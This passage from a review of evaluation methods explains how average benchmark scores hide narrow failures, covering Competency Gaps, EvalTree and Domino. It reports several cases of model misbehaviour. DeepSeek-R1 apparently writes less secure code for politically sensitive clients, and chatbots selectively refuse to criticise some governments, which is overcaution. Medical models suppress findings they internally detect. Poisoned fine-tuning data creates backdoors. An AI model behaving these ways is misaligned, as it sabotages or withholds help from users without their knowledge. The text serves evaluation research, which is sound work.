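Bohacek and colleagues' method, Competency Gaps, which they introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, takes its labels from a sparse autoencoder, so nobody has to label the items by hand. As the model reads an item, the autoencoder gives each feature a strength at every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Let t(c, i) be the average strength of feature c over the tokens of item i. Averaging stops long items from counting for more than short ones. Let T(c) be the sum of t(c, i) over all items in the benchmark. The coverage of the concept is then

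coverage(c) = T(c) / (average of T over all features in the dictionary)

A coverage of 1 means that the concept is as prominent in the benchmark as the average concept, and a coverage of zero means that it never appears. For performance, let sᵢ be the model's score on item i, as before:

performance(c) = (s₁ × t(c, 1) + s₂ × t(c, 2) + … + sₙ × t(c, n)) / T(c)

A concept's score is an average over benchmark items, weighted by how prominent the concept is in each item. Bohacek and colleagues combine several benchmarks by averaging their results, giving each benchmark equal weight regardless of size. The method requires little computation beyond running the benchmarks.

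If a feature had strength 1 on the ten hospice items and zero on everything else, its performance would be 48%, against an overall score of about 98%, and the defect would be obvious. But features are rarely active on only one concept. If the same feature were also active at a tenth of that strength on 100 unrelated items, those items together would have as much weight as the hospice items, and its performance would rise to 73%. A feature that responds to medicine in general would hide the defect almost as well as the overall average does.

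Bohacek and colleagues used ten benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. These covered most concepts very little and a few so heavily that those few dominated the average score. The most prominent concepts included football and markers for the start of a new conversation. Many of the least prominent concerned the assistant's own conduct, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to play a role.

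The ten benchmarks together missed 314 concepts entirely, about 1% of the dictionary, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the dictionary, but this matters less, since a test of arithmetic doesn't need to cover most subjects. When the researchers asked another language model which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, it chose between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. A concept missing from all ten is a more serious gap, particularly if it concerns how an assistant should treat its users.

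Bohacek and colleagues also used the method with another small model, Qwen3-4B, to look for pairs of concepts that almost never occurred together in MMLU. Two of the pairs they found were "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict" and "Historical events and organizations" with "Saudi Arabia/Middle East". A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. A list of single concepts would have missed both gaps if the concepts in each pair appeared often enough separately.

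### How far to trust the performance results

The performance results call for more caution than the coverage results. Llama 3.1 8B did well on concepts such as loops in computer programs and commitments to help the user. Bohacek and colleagues interpret its poor results on polite refusals and professional boundaries as a bias toward sycophancy. But the formula uses the benchmark's own score for each item. If a feature for polite refusal activates while the model reads a logic puzzle, the method records whether the model solved the puzzle, not how well it refuses requests. A low score for polite refusal is therefore a reason to test the model's refusals directly.

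Labels can also be misleading. One of the weak concepts for Llama, a text-only model, was "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision". The researchers looked at examples and found that the feature responded to image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. They also acknowledge that a concept may score badly because it tends to appear in hard questions, and the method does not correct for this.

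The results are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the items each time, the performance scores had a standard deviation of 0.014 on a scale from zero to one. But stability doesn't rule out the hard-question problem, because a concept that appears mainly in hard questions will score badly in every repetition.

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their results with those of AutoDetect, a system in which language models write test questions and grade the answers. AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories for Llama. Competency Gaps found weaknesses in 42 of those 43, but also in all 73 categories that AutoDetect had passed. Because it flagged 115 of the 116 categories, it would have agreed with nearly any list of weaknesses. It also reported more than 8,000 gaps outside AutoDetect's categories. Some may be real, but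 a feature that is active on only one or two items can score zero if the model happens to fail them.

Direct tests are more convincing, and Bohacek and colleagues ran one. Qwen3-4B had scored badly on the concept "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly 80% of the time without names and 30% of the time with them. They describe this as direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names.

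The result is only suggestive. The model answered correctly in eight of ten runs on one version and three of ten on the other, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, and all the runs used the same problem. One version also had names and the other had none, so any names might have lowered the model's accuracy, not just the ones used. Running the same problem with names such as Peter and John would test this, and running 20 or 30 different problems would show whether the pattern extends beyond this one.

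### EvalTree

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its concepts from the benchmark instead of from the model. A language model reads each item with its reference answer and writes a short phrase for the skill the item requires. The method then turns each phrase into an embedding and clusters the items into two to ten groups with similar skills. It divides each group again in the same way until it reaches individual items. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups inside it. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top, broad skills below it and single items at the bottom.

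To find weaknesses, the evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 90% correct. Starting with the broadest group, the program uses a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below the threshold. It reports a group only if accuracy is significantly below the threshold for both the group and every subgroup with at least 20 items. Otherwise it moves on to the subgroups. If a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, for instance, the program should report abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole. It reports no group with fewer than five items.

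On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the problems right in a group about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% in one about geometry and trigonometry. To check whether EvalTree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues made up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree generally identified these more accurately than two earlier methods. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when it was trained on general mathematics problems. Both experiments are stronger tests than the comparison with AutoDetect, because a method that flagged everything would have done badly in them.

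EvalTree does not correct for the number of groups it tests. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they choose the threshold, so in practice the 5% significance level applies to each group separately.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. When Zeng and colleagues grouped its prompts into a tree, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low in a group about inclusive and ethical communication, well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. The group contained many toxic requests, and GPT-4 ranked low because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, not because it misbehaved. An evaluator who finds a bad score in one group should therefore read some of the replies before concluding that the model has a defect.

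### How the two methods compare

Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree and Competency Gaps on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. EvalTree found weaknesses in skills, such as using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. Competency Gaps identified narrower features of the text, such as numbers with several digits. These features could help reveal misalignment, because a misaligned model may react to a detail unrelated to the skill a question requires.

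EvalTree has the more serious limitation for finding narrow misbehaviour. Its instructions require the language model to describe the skill each item tests without mentioning the item's specific content. A question about morphine in a hospice might be described as "explaining the risks and benefits of a treatment", with no mention of hospice care. Each item also belongs to only one branch. A letter to an insurer, a summary of a leaflet and a question about morphine would probably end up far apart because they call for different skills. If each of the ten hospice items landed in a separate group with 999 other items, every group would have an expected failure rate of 2.05%, the same as the whole benchmark.

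If the ten items were in one group, the binomial test would probably find the problem. A model with 90% accuracy, the threshold, would have about a 0.2% chance of answering five or fewer of the ten correctly. An evaluator could encourage this grouping by asking the language model to label subjects instead of skills, and the remaining steps should work the same way. A prompt about two subjects would still have to go on one branch.

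Competency Gaps avoids that restriction because an item can activate any number of features. It also measures every benchmark with the same dictionary, so an evaluator can see which concepts a benchmark is missing. A tree built from a benchmark can't show this because it has branches only for what the benchmark contains. But Competency Gaps needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders. An evaluator can use another model's autoencoder, but when Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama with one made for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, the broad themes were similar but the individual concepts did not match one to one.

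The paper also compares the number of concepts each method can handle, giving more than 16,000 for Competency Gaps and between 4 and 71 for EvalTree. This comparison is misleading because the larger number counts every concept in a dictionary, while the smaller ones count the weakness profiles that EvalTree produced on MATH. EvalTree's candidates are all the nodes in its tree, and there are at least as many nodes as benchmark items.

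### What a breakdown leaves out

Neither method can measure how a model behaves on a concept missing from the benchmark. Competency Gaps leaves performance undefined for such a concept because T(c) is zero and the formula would divide by it. A report that lists only the weakest concepts will omit this one, and a reader might mistake the omission for a good result. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing how many items test each concept and marking the concepts that have none.

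Evaluators can at least use the missing concepts to choose what to test next. Ten prompts for each of the 314 that Bohacek and colleagues found would make 3,140 prompts, fewer than many benchmarks contain. Some of the concepts would be unsuitable, since a feature may respond to punctuation or formatting, but a person could sort through all 314 in an afternoon.

Such a list can only include concepts in the autoencoder's dictionary. The dictionary may have broad features for hospitals and death but none for hospice care, in which case a defect confined to hospice care would be diluted in both. A larger dictionary might have a separate feature for hospice care, and Bohacek and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to give more precise results.

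A breakdown by concept also won't reveal a bad reply if the benchmark gave it full marks. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 difficult prompts, in which values conflicted, people could reasonably disagree or essential information was missing. Only 13.7% of the replies handled the difficulty as the researchers thought they should, for example by asking whether a user had authorisation before helping. Some of the other replies looked cautious or factually precise and might have passed an ordinary check for safety or helpfulness. The prompts were artificial and the standard was demanding, so the percentage doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

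## Documented cases and how training produces them

The best-known early cases involve image classifiers, where researchers could check every answer against a label. Newer cases involve chatbots, and the evidence for them is more uneven.

### Faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing face analysis benchmark and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set of photographs balanced by gender and skin type. If half of the darker-skinned people in the second benchmark were women, they would make up 6.9% of it, and a program that failed on 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else would still be about 97% accurate.

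The average hid these errors in the same way, although darker-skinned women are far too large a group to meet the 1% size limit and the errors look more like inability than misalignment. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies named in the audit later updated their products and greatly reduced the gaps. NIST tests then found that false positive rates in face recognition differed by orders of magnitude between demographic groups.

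Gaps of that size have also appeared in a system that British police use to search a national database for a suspect's face. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system at a lower setting and found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier. Measuring a gap does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system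 because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

### Collapsed lungs

The chest drain problem mentioned earlier comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues. They studied a neural network for detecting 14 conditions on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

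Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Patients with drains made up 80% of the cases, so they dominated the overall result. They had already been treated, so the detector did worse on the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis. The researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that a single label covers distinct groups that nobody has labelled separately.

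*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, November 2026) reports a more extreme failure on the same condition. Kale and Bajwa tested whether five models that answer questions about images could detect seven findings in X-rays, using 432 X-rays with each finding and 432 without it. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. On a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, the same two models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest. Both produced fluent explanations for their answers, often describing the lungs as fully expanded.

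These two models' overall accuracy, 53.4% and 51.8%, was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the average was not very misleading, despite the paper's title. Qwen2.5-VL also missed every case of fluid around the lungs. MedGemma's average was more misleading. It had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, but missed 62% of collapsed lungs and reported atelectasis, a partial collapse, on 68% of the X-rays that did not show it.

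The study is more useful for distinguishing misalignment from inability. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the failing models' internal activity, and it could detect collapsed lungs that the models had reported as absent. They conclude that the models represented the condition weakly and also suppressed it in their answers. A score of zero on a concept therefore doesn't prove that a model has no information about it.

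### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

The earlier payroll example resembles a finding in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reports of insecure AI-written code, which is a reason to check its numbers carefully but not to dismiss them.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access, and 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. One version described only an assistant that generates code. The others added a client, a place or both, such as a financial institution, a company in Taiwan, or an organisation run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. None of these additions changed what the code had to do. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each version, which gave 30,250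 responses per model. It tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add.

Another language model graded the security of each response from 1 to 5. With no added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the client was an industrial control system "based in Tibet", the figure was 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but gives no rates.

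In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare, 2025), Uren suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it published the rate for one very specific scenario. Uren assumes the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan clients were less bad.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be

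√(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) = 0.038

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The gap of 0.082 is 2.2 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.03. That would be moderate evidence if CrowdStrike had chosen this client in advance. But it compared 120 versions with the baseline. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, about two of the 120 would look at least this much worse by chance. A standard correction for 120 comparisons, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 120, requires a p-value below 0.0004. The gap would miss that threshold even if the baseline were known exactly, since the p-value would then be about 0.001.

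This calculation treats the responses as independent, but both versions used the same 50 tasks. A task-by-task comparison might give stronger evidence because it would remove differences in task difficulty. Combining the results for all the clients in Tibet would also help. Outsiders can't do either, because CrowdStrike did not publish the full results. A new test of one phrase chosen beforehand would need about 410 responses with the phrase and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large.

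The grading adds some uncertainty. On 85 responses that a CrowdStrike employee also graded by hand, the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. With so few responses, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 95%. Random grading errors would make a real gap look smaller. However, if the judge graded code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet, that bias could create a gap where none existed. Removing such mentions before grading would rule this out.

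CrowdStrike has stronger evidence about refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. DeepSeek-R1 would plan the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then reply only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

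### Criticism of governments

Western models also refuse some political requests selectively, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's decisions about online content, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, with requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

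The models refused 34% of requests for a critical flyer or limerick about the restrictive places, but only 14% for the permissive ones. The difference did not extend to other kinds of request. Models declined to give a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused over 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence. If the Board had averaged all seven of its prompts, the 20-point gap would have shrunk to about five points.

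Averaging over models also hides large differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the flyers and limericks for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. When asked for a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles, Claude wrote one all five times. It never wrote one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and it sometimes said it did not produce such material about any political leader. Some of the Board's other figures for single models need caution. For example, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests according to the text, but a quarter of those about Taiwan according to a table.

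The Oversight Board worries that protesters in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China than with one about another country. But its flyer prompt set the protest in the country being protested, so a model could reasonably infer that someone handing out the flyer there might go to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The Board could test this explanation by setting the protest at an embassy in Australia.

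Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Concern about local law cannot explain this, because criticising the government is legal in Taiwan. The model may be reacting to Taiwan's dispute with China. The two DeepSeek models rarely refused to give an opinion, but DeepSeek-V3 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 sided with the Turkish authorities in 2% of its answers about them.

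### Political issues in Sweden

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and elsewhere, tested six models before Sweden's 2026 election. They paired each of 107 policy proposals with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and asked each model for neutral, positive and negative versions, which produced 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text's support for the proposal on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −2 to +2.

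They then measured the average distance between each model's positions and each party's across 97 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok look the same on this measure, both averaging a distance of 1.49 from the Social Democrats.

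The results for single proposals are quite different. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. Grok was also more supportive of deporting people for minor offences and of imprisoning children.

These gaps are more convincing statistically than CrowdStrike's. Ratings between −2 and +2 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so with about 77 texts per proposal, the gap on undocumented migrants is roughly five standard errors even in the worst case, enough to remain significant after correcting for 107 proposals. The main weakness is the grading, because Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the ratings against human judgement. Their neutral prompts also lean toward support; one asks for an essay on why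 Sweden should adopt the euro. This may help explain why no model mostly opposed any proposal, but it doesn't explain the differences between models, since they all received the same prompts.

Whether Grok's positions count as misaligned depends on whose standard applies. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, points out in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. If xAI trained the model to do that, these texts may be what the developer intended. A user who asks for neutral help and gets an argument for one side could still call it a failure.

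### Dialect

The trigger can also be how a user writes. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, who gave language models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. For each sentence, they measured how likely the model was to choose various stereotypical adjectives. The models favoured more negative adjectives for the African American Vernacular English version. When the prompt stated a person's race, the same models were much more positive.

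Haq and Saldías (2026) add in *Dialect vs Demographics* that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A likely explanation is that the training discouraged negative remarks about named groups but did not affect how the models responded to dialect. A test that names the group would then give a falsely reassuring result.

Later research has extended the experiment. *From a River in Gilead* examines whether the prejudice concerns race, the prestige of a dialect, or both, and covers varieties from outside the United States, such as Nigerian Standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model directly compares texts in two dialects. These studies measure the stereotypes a model associates with a text, so they do not show how often real applicants or customers receive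 worse treatment.

Haq and Saldías gave two small open models 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user began by saying they were Black, Singaporean or white. In others, the user didn't state an identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. With the dialect instructions, refusals fell almost to zero and the replies were closer to the reference text, but they were also more negative about sensitive subjects.

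The result may depend on the wording, because the researchers used only one instruction for each dialect. A language model helped draft these instructions, and no native speakers wrote them. The African American English version asked for "a quick lil'" sentence, and that casual tone might itself have made refusals less likely. Testing casual instructions in standard English would show whether it did.

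### Scarce data and poor labels

Training can leave narrow failures in place for much the same reason that an average score hides them. It reduces a model's average loss, a measure of its errors on the training data, and examples involving a particular concept count toward that average only in proportion to their share of the data. If they make up 0.1% of the data, halving the model's errors on them lowers the average no more than a tiny improvement everywhere else would. Training therefore does little to correct a mistake that affects only that concept.

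According to research cited by Haq and Saldías, for example, African American English appears in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. Reinforcement learning can further disadvantage the dialect. Another study they cite found that reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, often give lower scores to text written in it.

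A model can do worse on a common concept than on a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. Metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the network detected them with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, and its AUC was only 0.76. Implants are easy to see, but joint disease is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of cases with the disease as abnormal. An evaluator who looks only for rare concepts could miss a common one with unreliable labels.

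### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't cause it, like the chest drain. It can make a model fail on a group that seems unrelated to the cue. Researchers already knew that collapsed-lung detectors perform differently on men and women, even when the training data contain equal numbers of both. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues traced much of this gap to drains. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one dataset, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. When the test data had equal shares of drains for both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

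A second shortcut involved atelectasis. The model had apparently learned to treat wires from a heart monitor as a sign of the disease. Among patients without atelectasis, the wires appeared on 95% of the X-rays in the group where the model did worst, and on only 10% in the group where it did best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared on 50% of the X-rays in the worst group and 99% in the best.

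The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the labels came partly from non-experts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the dataset's collapsed-lung cases, but the share is below half under the labels that Olesen and colleagues used. Still, the study shows that a model can do worse on one group because of a defect defined by a different feature. A developer who saw only the gap between men and women might add more X-rays of women to the training data, but this would not stop the model from relying on drains.

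### Training aimed at particular subjects

Developers also deliberately train models to treat some subjects differently, and the effects can spread further than they intend. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that political training taught the model to associate Falun Gong and Uyghurs with something bad, and that this association affected its code, as a form of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this, and the explanation also assumes that the insecure code is a real pattern.

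Training data can have a similar effect without any decision by the developer. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a *Nature* study from May of models trained on text that governments had influenced. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

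The Oversight Board could not determine which of these causes produced the refusals it recorded. It suspects weak differences come from the training data and more consistent ones come from later training. Researchers could test this by comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, if the developer has released both.

### Context confusion

Fine-tuning can also create a narrow failure even when every training example is good. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call this context confusion in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. For example, advising a scientist to keep research data is good because it helps others reproduce the work, but the same advice about the personal data of an app's users could violate their privacy.

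The researchers built three pairs of subjects like this one. In the second, the training data recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions concerned fairness between men and women. In the third, the training data described dangerous acts factually, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and the test questions concerned people's physical safety. For each pair, a language model wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The researchers removed the few training examples that an AI judge considered misaligned, then fine-tuned four small open models. These are the percentages of misaligned answers from one of them, Qwen3-8B:

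| Test | Before fine-tuning | After animal breeding data | After research data | After dangerous-act data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 17.0 |
| Emergent misalignment questions | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

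Each dataset caused misbehaviour mainly in the matching subject. Scores on the three general tests at the bottom changed much less, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss the problem. The other models showed a broadly similar pattern, with some spillover into other subjects. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, training on the data about dangerous acts raised the rate of misaligned answers on privacy from 2.4% to 13.0%.

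Rewording the privacy questions reduced the misbehaviour but left it well above its original level, so the models were not reacting only to particular words. Adding general safety examples to the research data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Adding just 50 good examples about privacy brought the rate back to where it had started. To make this repair, a developer has to know which subject needs it.

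Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to how the models represent questions internally. Before fine-tuning, a question about research data and one about app data produce similar activity, probably because they have a similar structure. Fine-tuning shifts the activity for the training questions in a direction that triggers the new behaviour, and the activity for similar questions shifts too. To test this, the researchers added the average shift to the original model's activity while it read the test questions. This produced many more misaligned answers than adding a random shift.

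In another experiment, they made the two kinds of question less similar during fine-tuning, and misbehaviour fell in most cases. That result is less clear-cut because the models also learned the training data somewhat less well, which could explain part of the drop.

The test questions closely mirrored the training examples, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary fine-tuning would produce. The researchers also trained models on 391 examples from Dolly, an existing public dataset. These examples ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. The resulting models gave more misaligned answers about which kinds of job applicant to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. But the researchers again wrote test questions to resemble the training examples, so the experiment shows that existing data can cause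 context confusion but doesn't show that this happens often.

If the explanation is right, someone with access to the original model and the fine-tuning data could search for sensitive questions that the model represents much as it does the training questions, and test those first. Bakman and colleagues did not try this, and they describe finding the vulnerable subjects in advance as the main practical difficulty.

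Checking training data is also an incomplete defence against deliberate sabotage. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would barely produce.

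## Slice discovery: grouping errors without group labels

Competency Gaps and EvalTree attach concepts to a benchmark's items and then look for low scores. In slice discovery, an algorithm first groups similar inputs that the model handles badly, and someone then tries to say what they have in common. Researchers developed the idea mainly for image classifiers, partly in response to hidden stratification, because photographs and X-rays rarely come with labels for the groups that matter.

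### The problem Domino set out to solve

Much later work builds on Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, or compares itself with it. They state the problem formally. Suppose the data contain several slices on which a classifier does worse than elsewhere, each one a concept that an expert would recognise. Let Sᵤ be 1 if an input belongs to slice u and 0 if it does not. The algorithm receives the classifier and a set of inputs with correct labels, but not the values of S. It returns slicing functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, each of which marks an input as in or out. The result is a success if every true slice u has some function ψᵥ for which

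P(Sᵤ = 1 | ψᵥ = 1) > β

In words, more than a share β of the inputs that the function picks out must belong to the true slice.

This criterion is lenient. A function that picks ten photographs from a true slice of a thousand can pass, although it misses the other 990. The criterion also doesn't penalize useless output. If an algorithm returns 25 groups and one of them matches the only true slice, it passes, but an evaluator who doesn't know which group matches still has to investigate all 25.

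### How Domino works

Domino first turns each input into an embedding. For everyday photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to embed images and text in the same space. The evaluator needs the classifier's predictions but not its internal activations.

The next step is clustering. An ordinary clustering algorithm would group similar photographs whether or not the classifier got them right. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried adding each item's error to its embedding as one more number, but this often failed, probably because one number counts for little among hundreds. Domino instead assumes that each cluster has a typical location, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. For an item with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, it calculates how well the item fits cluster j:

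P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

P(j) is the cluster's share of the data, and P(z | j) is a bell curve around the cluster's centre. The algorithm divides each item among the clusters in proportion to these products, recalculates every cluster from its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with similarity. A higher γ favours clusters with many errors over clusters whose members look alike.

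Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by how far the predictions differ from the correct labels. For each top cluster, it averages the embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase from a list that best matches the difference. For one large collection of photographs, the phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Domino can't name a concept that is missing from the list.

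### An example with invented data

Suppose a moderation filter checks 1,000 harmless posts on a forum about country life and wrongly flags 50 of them as threats. A clustering algorithm finds three groups:

| Cluster | Posts | Wrongly flagged | Failure rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Gardening | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Deer hunting | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.64 |

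The ranking score adds up the differences between the correct and predicted shares of posts with each label. In the hunting cluster, all the posts are harmless, but the filter labels only 68% harmless, a difference of 0.32. It labels the other 32% as threats, which adds another 0.32.

Now consider one of the flagged gardening posts, which recommends a knife for pruning roses. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding be a single number. Gardening is centred on 0 and hunting on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the post lies at 1. All the correct labels are the same, so they cancel out. The odds that the post belongs with gardening instead of hunting are

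(0.4 × e^(−0.5) × 0.02^γ) / (0.1 × e^(−4.5) × 0.32^γ) ≈ 218 / 16^γ

If γ is 0, errors don't count and the odds are 218 to 1 for gardening. At γ = 1 they fall to about 14 to 1, and at γ = 2 hunting is slightly more likely. At γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the odds are five billion to one for hunting. The hunting cluster would then take in flagged posts on any subject and become a cluster of posts the filter gets wrong.

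Real embeddings are much longer. Domino usually shortens them to 128 numbers, but if each of those favoured gardening by only 1.25 to 1, together they would favour it by 1.25¹²⁸, or about 2.5 trillion to one, which outweighs the 1.1 trillion from 16¹⁰. No single value of γ therefore suits every dataset. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when their failure rates are not high. A γ that was too high may be one reason Domino's top group of celebrity photographs, described earlier, had no obvious theme.

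### How often it finds the slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a slice on which they knew the model did badly. Domino found the known slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For everyday photographs, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. These figures may be slightly too low, because a trained model can have other real weaknesses that nobody labelled, and finding those earned no credit. Domino still missed most of the known slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

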